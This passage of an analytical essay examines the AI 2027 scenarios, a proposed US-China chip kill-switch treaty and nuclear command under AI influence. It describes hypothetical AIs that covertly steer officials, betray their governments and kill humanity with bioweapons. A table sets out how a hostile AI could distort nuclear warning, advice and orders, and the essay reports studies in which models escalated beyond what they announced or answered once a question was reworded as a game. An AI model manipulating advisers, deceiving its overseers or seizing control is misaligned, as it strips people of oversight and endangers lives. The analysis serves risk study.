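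- Each country would build its new datacenters near the other's territory, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In a crisis the rival could seize them, and the staff would probably destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Unlike in the original, the two countries arrange the sabotage in advance and try to make it bloodless. Kokotajlo points out that if China had to fire missiles at datacenters in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, the strike could easily start a world war. He wants destroying chips to be an "off-ramp" from such a war.

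Both nuclear arsenals would remain under human control for more than a decade. The kill switches would give a frightened government a drastic step to take before it considered using missiles. They could also cause a nuclear scare. If a country's early-warning system ran on chips that its rival could switch off, losing those chips would look like the start of a first strike. Such a treaty would need to keep nuclear warning and command systems off those chips.

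### Would anyone press the switch?

If the United States fired nuclear missiles at China, radars and satellites would detect them, and both governments know this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, argues that dangerous AI research gives no such clear signal, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. The critique adds that a country might use its switch for other reasons. For example, China could decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, and that destroying both countries' chips would put it ahead.

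Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, asked Kokotajlo about a related problem raised by the researcher Tom Davidson. A country that switched off its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, with enormous damage to its economy, so it might let a violation pass. Kokotajlo replies that the damage should be severe, so that governments don't destroy chips over a tariff dispute, and that a country facing total defeat would still accept it. He concedes that other countries might back down if an American president restarted the race and claimed that it was probably safe, but he thinks the world would still be better off for the years of slower research and public scrutiny.

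Davidson prefers to limit the growth of computing power and let software improve, so that a broken deal would leave no stockpile. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable datacenters may invite a pre-emptive attack, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on forces that can survive one. How serious this is depends on the switches. If each switch works whatever happens to the other, attacking first gains nothing, because the victim can still switch off the attacker's chips. If a country thinks it can disable its rival's switch, or has secretly stored chips of its own, attacking first becomes tempting. The switches would then need the kind of protection countries now give their missile submarines.

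### The political bargain

The United States and China can share a fear and still disagree about which of them should be stronger. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

Kokotajlo agrees that publishing the research is a serious concession to China. In exchange, the United States would keep some of its advantage in computing power under Plan A, and he would leave the exact terms to negotiators. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new chips, but China would keep everything it had learned from American research. An American president would therefore have good reason to ask for more in return.

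The plan also leaves open how the two governments would settle disputes. In one of its examples, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning on the job, which frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The President calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining and threats on both sides, they agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It argues that agreements normally set rules to narrow such conflicts, and that leaders won't put their economies at a rival's mercy without such rules. Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement is better than no deal.

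The critique also argues that China would probably feel no need to sign. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other fields. Kokotajlo answers that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States might become more interested. If that is true, it suggests that one country will usually have a reason to refuse. In the slowdown ending, the two AIs are about equal in December 2027, and the governments still can't agree.

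A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement sees an obstacle in Washington too. US leaders would have no reason to make a deal with China unless they believed in superintelligence. If they believed in it strongly enough to make the deal, they would probably not leave it to private companies, but Plan A does.

Kokotajlo's best evidence that governments might change their minds is the roughly 100 war games his team has run. In many of these games, though not most, players representing the United States and China agreed to shut down AI worldwide, usually only after a superintelligence had escaped human control. The results suggest that fear could lead rivals to make a deal, but probably too late.

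Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a stricter treaty that would track chips and limit the training of new models. They published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They accept that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections might expose secrets, but they consider a race more dangerous. Their treaty would face much the same opposition in Washington.

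### Would China cheat?

An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank specialising in nuclear strategy, argues that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed limits on AI. It compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. The essay says China gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up, because it is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them.

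The Soviet Union's record on arms treaties is mixed. After signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, it secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme. But under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which gave inspectors access to missile sites, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed 2,692 missiles. This suggests that the quality of the inspections matters at least as much as the honesty of the government.

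Plan A assumes both countries will try to cheat. Kokotajlo and his colleagues worked through a case in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Since governments could inspect nearly all the computing power useful for AI, little would be left for a secret project. Kokotajlo argues that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do it in a few months.

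The open projects' advantage is less reassuring than that comparison suggests, because they would have to abandon the deal before using it, and their governments would first have to discover the secret project. Meanwhile, the cheater could read all the research that the others had to publish. Kokotajlo himself trusts the advantage for only a few years and says a covert project could achieve a great deal over decades.

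He has another reason to think cheating would be unattractive. A country that secretly builds a superintelligence might lose control of it, whereas extra warheads endanger mainly the country's rival. This risk would discourage Chinese leaders only if they believed it was real, and he says they probably don't yet.

The warheads also give the honest country some protection. A cheater that reached superintelligence first would still have to build and test weapons to disarm its rival. That would give the rival at least some time to restart its own research, disperse its launchers and destroy the cheater's declared datacenters. If both countries had given up their warheads, a much smaller lead might be enough for conquest.

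## Would leaders still control their nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons protect a government only while its leaders can recognise a threat, decide to fire and get the order to their launch crews. In both endings of *AI 2027*, nuclear-armed governments fall in 2030, and nobody fires a nuclear weapon.

### The attack and the coup

By early 2030 in the race ending, robots and factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build where people live, because trillions of dollars are involved and it has captured governments and the media. After about three months, it finds the remaining people too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and they infect almost everyone without anyone noticing. It then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors,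 including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

The attack works mainly because leaders don't recognise it in time. Early-warning satellites and radars are designed to detect missiles, and once people start dying, a president has hours at most to work out what is happening. Few people suspect Consensus-1, because every week without treachery has made them trust it more. Even a leader who guessed correctly would have no obvious target, because the AI's factories and datacenters are all over the world, including in the leader's own country.

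Submarine crews are a bigger problem for Consensus-1, since they are cut off from the infection and still have working missiles. An American crew would need a valid order, and everyone able to send one may be dead. A British crew could open the prime minister's letter, but they couldn't learn from it who had destroyed their country. AI 2027 doesn't explain how the drones find the submarines. Watching a whole ocean at once could take millions of drones, but by 2030 the robot factories could probably build that many. The drones could also wait for the crews to run out of food and come home.

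Human access to nuclear weapons was one reason Agent-5 was cautious in 2027. By 2030 a launch would hurt the AIs much less. The warheads on one American submarine could wreck many factories but not an economy that covers several continents and much of the sea.

In the slowdown ending, surprisingly widespread pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests grow into a bloodless coup, with help from drones, and elections follow. Chinese leaders recognise what is happening, since they conclude that DeepCent-2 has betrayed them. So either the General Secretary can't get a launch order through, or he decides not to give one.

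China's leader has good reasons not to use his nuclear weapons to stop the coup. Bombing the protesters would destroy his own cities. Attacking the United States, whose AI helped plan the coup, would bring retaliation without restoring him to power. But he could threaten to attack unless the Americans called off their AI, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why he doesn't try.

China's leader might not be able to control his nuclear weapons in 2030, because AI systems may run the services that connect him to his forces. In August 1991, hardliners trying to seize power in the Soviet Union held the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday home in Crimea. They cut his communications, including those he would have needed to authorise a nuclear launch. They didn't need to find any submarines or silos to do this, because they already ran the services that connected him to his forces. The coup collapsed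 within days and nobody fired a missile.

Similar events happen in other countries, which the scenario doesn't name. If they include Russia or North Korea, the scenario depends on more leaders losing power without using their nuclear weapons, including some who may be more willing to take risks.

### How a launch order works

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Military leaders can advise the president, but they must pass on and carry out the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't require their agreement or that of Congress. The policy dates from 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. In China, the authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear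 War, but Humans Might* (2026).

An AI trying to prevent a launch would therefore have to mislead or isolate only one person at first. Deputies provide some protection against this. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the United States has at various times relied on a clear line of succession and on letting lower commanders act. Soviet leaders had no clear succession and didn't trust their generals enough to delegate, so they built the semi-automatic Perimeter system. Long thinks similar leaders today might be tempted by an AI that imitates their decisions after they die.

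AI could help at several points before and during a launch. The uses in the table come from the same publication, but the forms of interference are inferences.

| Step | How AI could help | How a hostile AI could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Compare satellite and radar data with records of past launches | Hide an attack or invent one |
| Advice | Find information for the president and suggest options | Leave out an option or exaggerate its costs |
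| Planning | Sort satellite images and draft new attack plans | Steer attacks away from its own datacenters |
| Communication | Route orders around damaged links | Delay an order or falsely report that it arrived |

Long finds no sharp line between an ordinary reference tool and an AI adviser. The president already has a binder, the Black Book, with material for making a nuclear decision quickly. Officials could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let the software offer information the president hadn't thought to ask for. Eventually it might recommend what to do. Long thinks each change could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

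He is less worried about early warning, which already relies heavily on automation, and expects AI to add only a modest risk of false alarms. But he is considering systems that make unintended errors, whereas a deceptive AI like Agent-5 could time an error to do the most damage.

### The case that leaders will keep AI out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

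The AI Frontiers article gives several reasons to expect these commitments to last. Political leaders trust their own judgement and wouldn't hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power with a machine. Armed forces also have little need for AI in this role. AI helps them find and hit thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, but nuclear targets are usually large and planners choose most of them in advance. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train an AI on.

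The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. A secret project wouldn't appear among published requests, but the result fits the Chinese leadership's wish to direct military operations from Beijing.

These arguments make it unlikely that a government would deliberately give an AI the power to launch, but neither ending depends on that. In both, the AIs need nuclear weapons to stay unused, and it is enough that human leaders never order a launch.

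The article also predicts that leaders wouldn't blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. A trusted adviser rarely needs leaders to go against their judgement, because it can shape that judgement beforehand by choosing what to tell them. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London says "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He adds that strategists already use such models for advice, and he expects this use to grow as the models improve.

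### The case that influence is enough

By December 2027 in the race ending, almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours every day. Within months most senior officials trust it as an adviser, and losing it would feel like losing both their laptop and their best friend. Officials who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do. Its advice is excellent, but it plays down arguments for anything that would hurt its interests. A president could keep every promise about human control of nuclear weapons and still base his decisions about them on what Agent-5 had told him.

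An appendix to AI 2027 describes how a person who secretly controlled such AIs could seize power. An AI acting for itself could use many of the same methods. It could give officials advice that seemed helpful but worked against them. Loyal AIs could replace human subordinates, who might otherwise refuse an order or warn someone. Soldiers' loyalties would matter much less once armies of drones and robots were stronger than human forces. The General Secretary could then still have legal authority over China's missiles while AIs controlled his guards and telephone.

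The AI Frontiers article itself describes ways AI could distort human decisions. Deepfakes and other disinformation have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders under pressure also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, so whichever AI prepared the first briefing would have great influence.

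Preventing a launch is easier than causing one, because a launch fails if any step fails. Suppose leaders must recognise an attack, decide to respond and send the order, and crews must carry it out. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, a launch happens about 66% of the time (0.9^4). If an AI reduces the chance that one step works to 1%, a launch happens about 0.7% of the time.

In the race ending, though, Consensus-1 has to prevent launches by nine countries at once. If each country independently has a 0.7% chance of launching, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. An AI that cares so much about reliability would probably want better odds, or would wait until a few missiles could no longer do it serious harm. Both are consistent with its long delay before the attack.

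### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested how today's language models behave when they play national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced their intended action. Each then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and this choice didn't have to match the announcement. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

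The models played 21 games over 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one threatened a full strategic attack. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

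GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

The rules explain part of these results. A side gains territory when it takes a more extreme action than its opponent, and it wins once it has gained enough. A model that makes concessions loses territory, so it isn't surprising that none did. Payne also gave one of the fictional leaders a high tolerance for risk. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding statistically and that newer models may behave differently.

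Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with real countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

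The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Payne counts whole games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. An average game contains about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). Payne's scoring rule, his deadlines and the influence of earlier moves could explain much of the remaining difference.

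The benchmark also shows that such advice can be unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States, perhaps partly because they were following each country's known policies.

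Wording can change whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused when researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Only one country in that game had nuclear weapons, so a strike carried no risk of retaliation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) shows that simple changes to instructions and settings can make a model's advice considerably more or less aggressive. A careful government could use such changes to correct a model that gives bad advice, but whoever controls the settings can also influence what a leader hears.

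### From simulated leaders to AI negotiators

In the slowdown ending, AIs steer both sides of the June 2028 summit and then bargain with each other in July. Payne's models instead chose actions for a country, and the rules offered no treaty that could leave both sides better off. Their refusal to make concessions is therefore weak evidence about whether Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 could reach a deal.

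The benchmark does include arms control questions, in which a model had to choose between cooperating and refusing. GLM, a Chinese model, refused 72% of the time, while ERNIE, also Chinese, cooperated 59% of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original format therefore missed some willingness to bargain, though 24 answers are too few to measure how much.

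The models in these studies also had nothing at stake, whereas a nuclear war would harm the scenario's superintelligences. The superintelligences can therefore firmly oppose nuclear war while pursuing goals that are bad for people. An AI adviser could be very unlikely to recommend a nuclear strike and still be unsafe.

Payne's results on deception are more relevant. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, in 60% to 70% of cases it went further than it had announced. The game allowed bluffing, but Payne did not tell the models to bluff. Claude's honesty at low stakes was therefore a poor guide to how it acted at high stakes, as was GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline to how it acted when there was one. In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders mistakenly rely on the same kind of evidence when they trust DeepCent-2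 because it has served them well.

Neither study measures whether an AI can change a human leader's mind. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer. Participants from the US Military Academy and the general public identify an aircraft, receive advice that supposedly comes from an AI or a human analyst, and can then change their answer. Some of the advice is wrong, so the experiment can measure how readily people follow bad advice. But the aircraft question has a correct answer, while a leader weighing a treaty or a launch may have no way to check the advice. A closer test of the scenario would give officials months of reliable help from an AI, then one recommendation that served the AI's interests instead of theirs.
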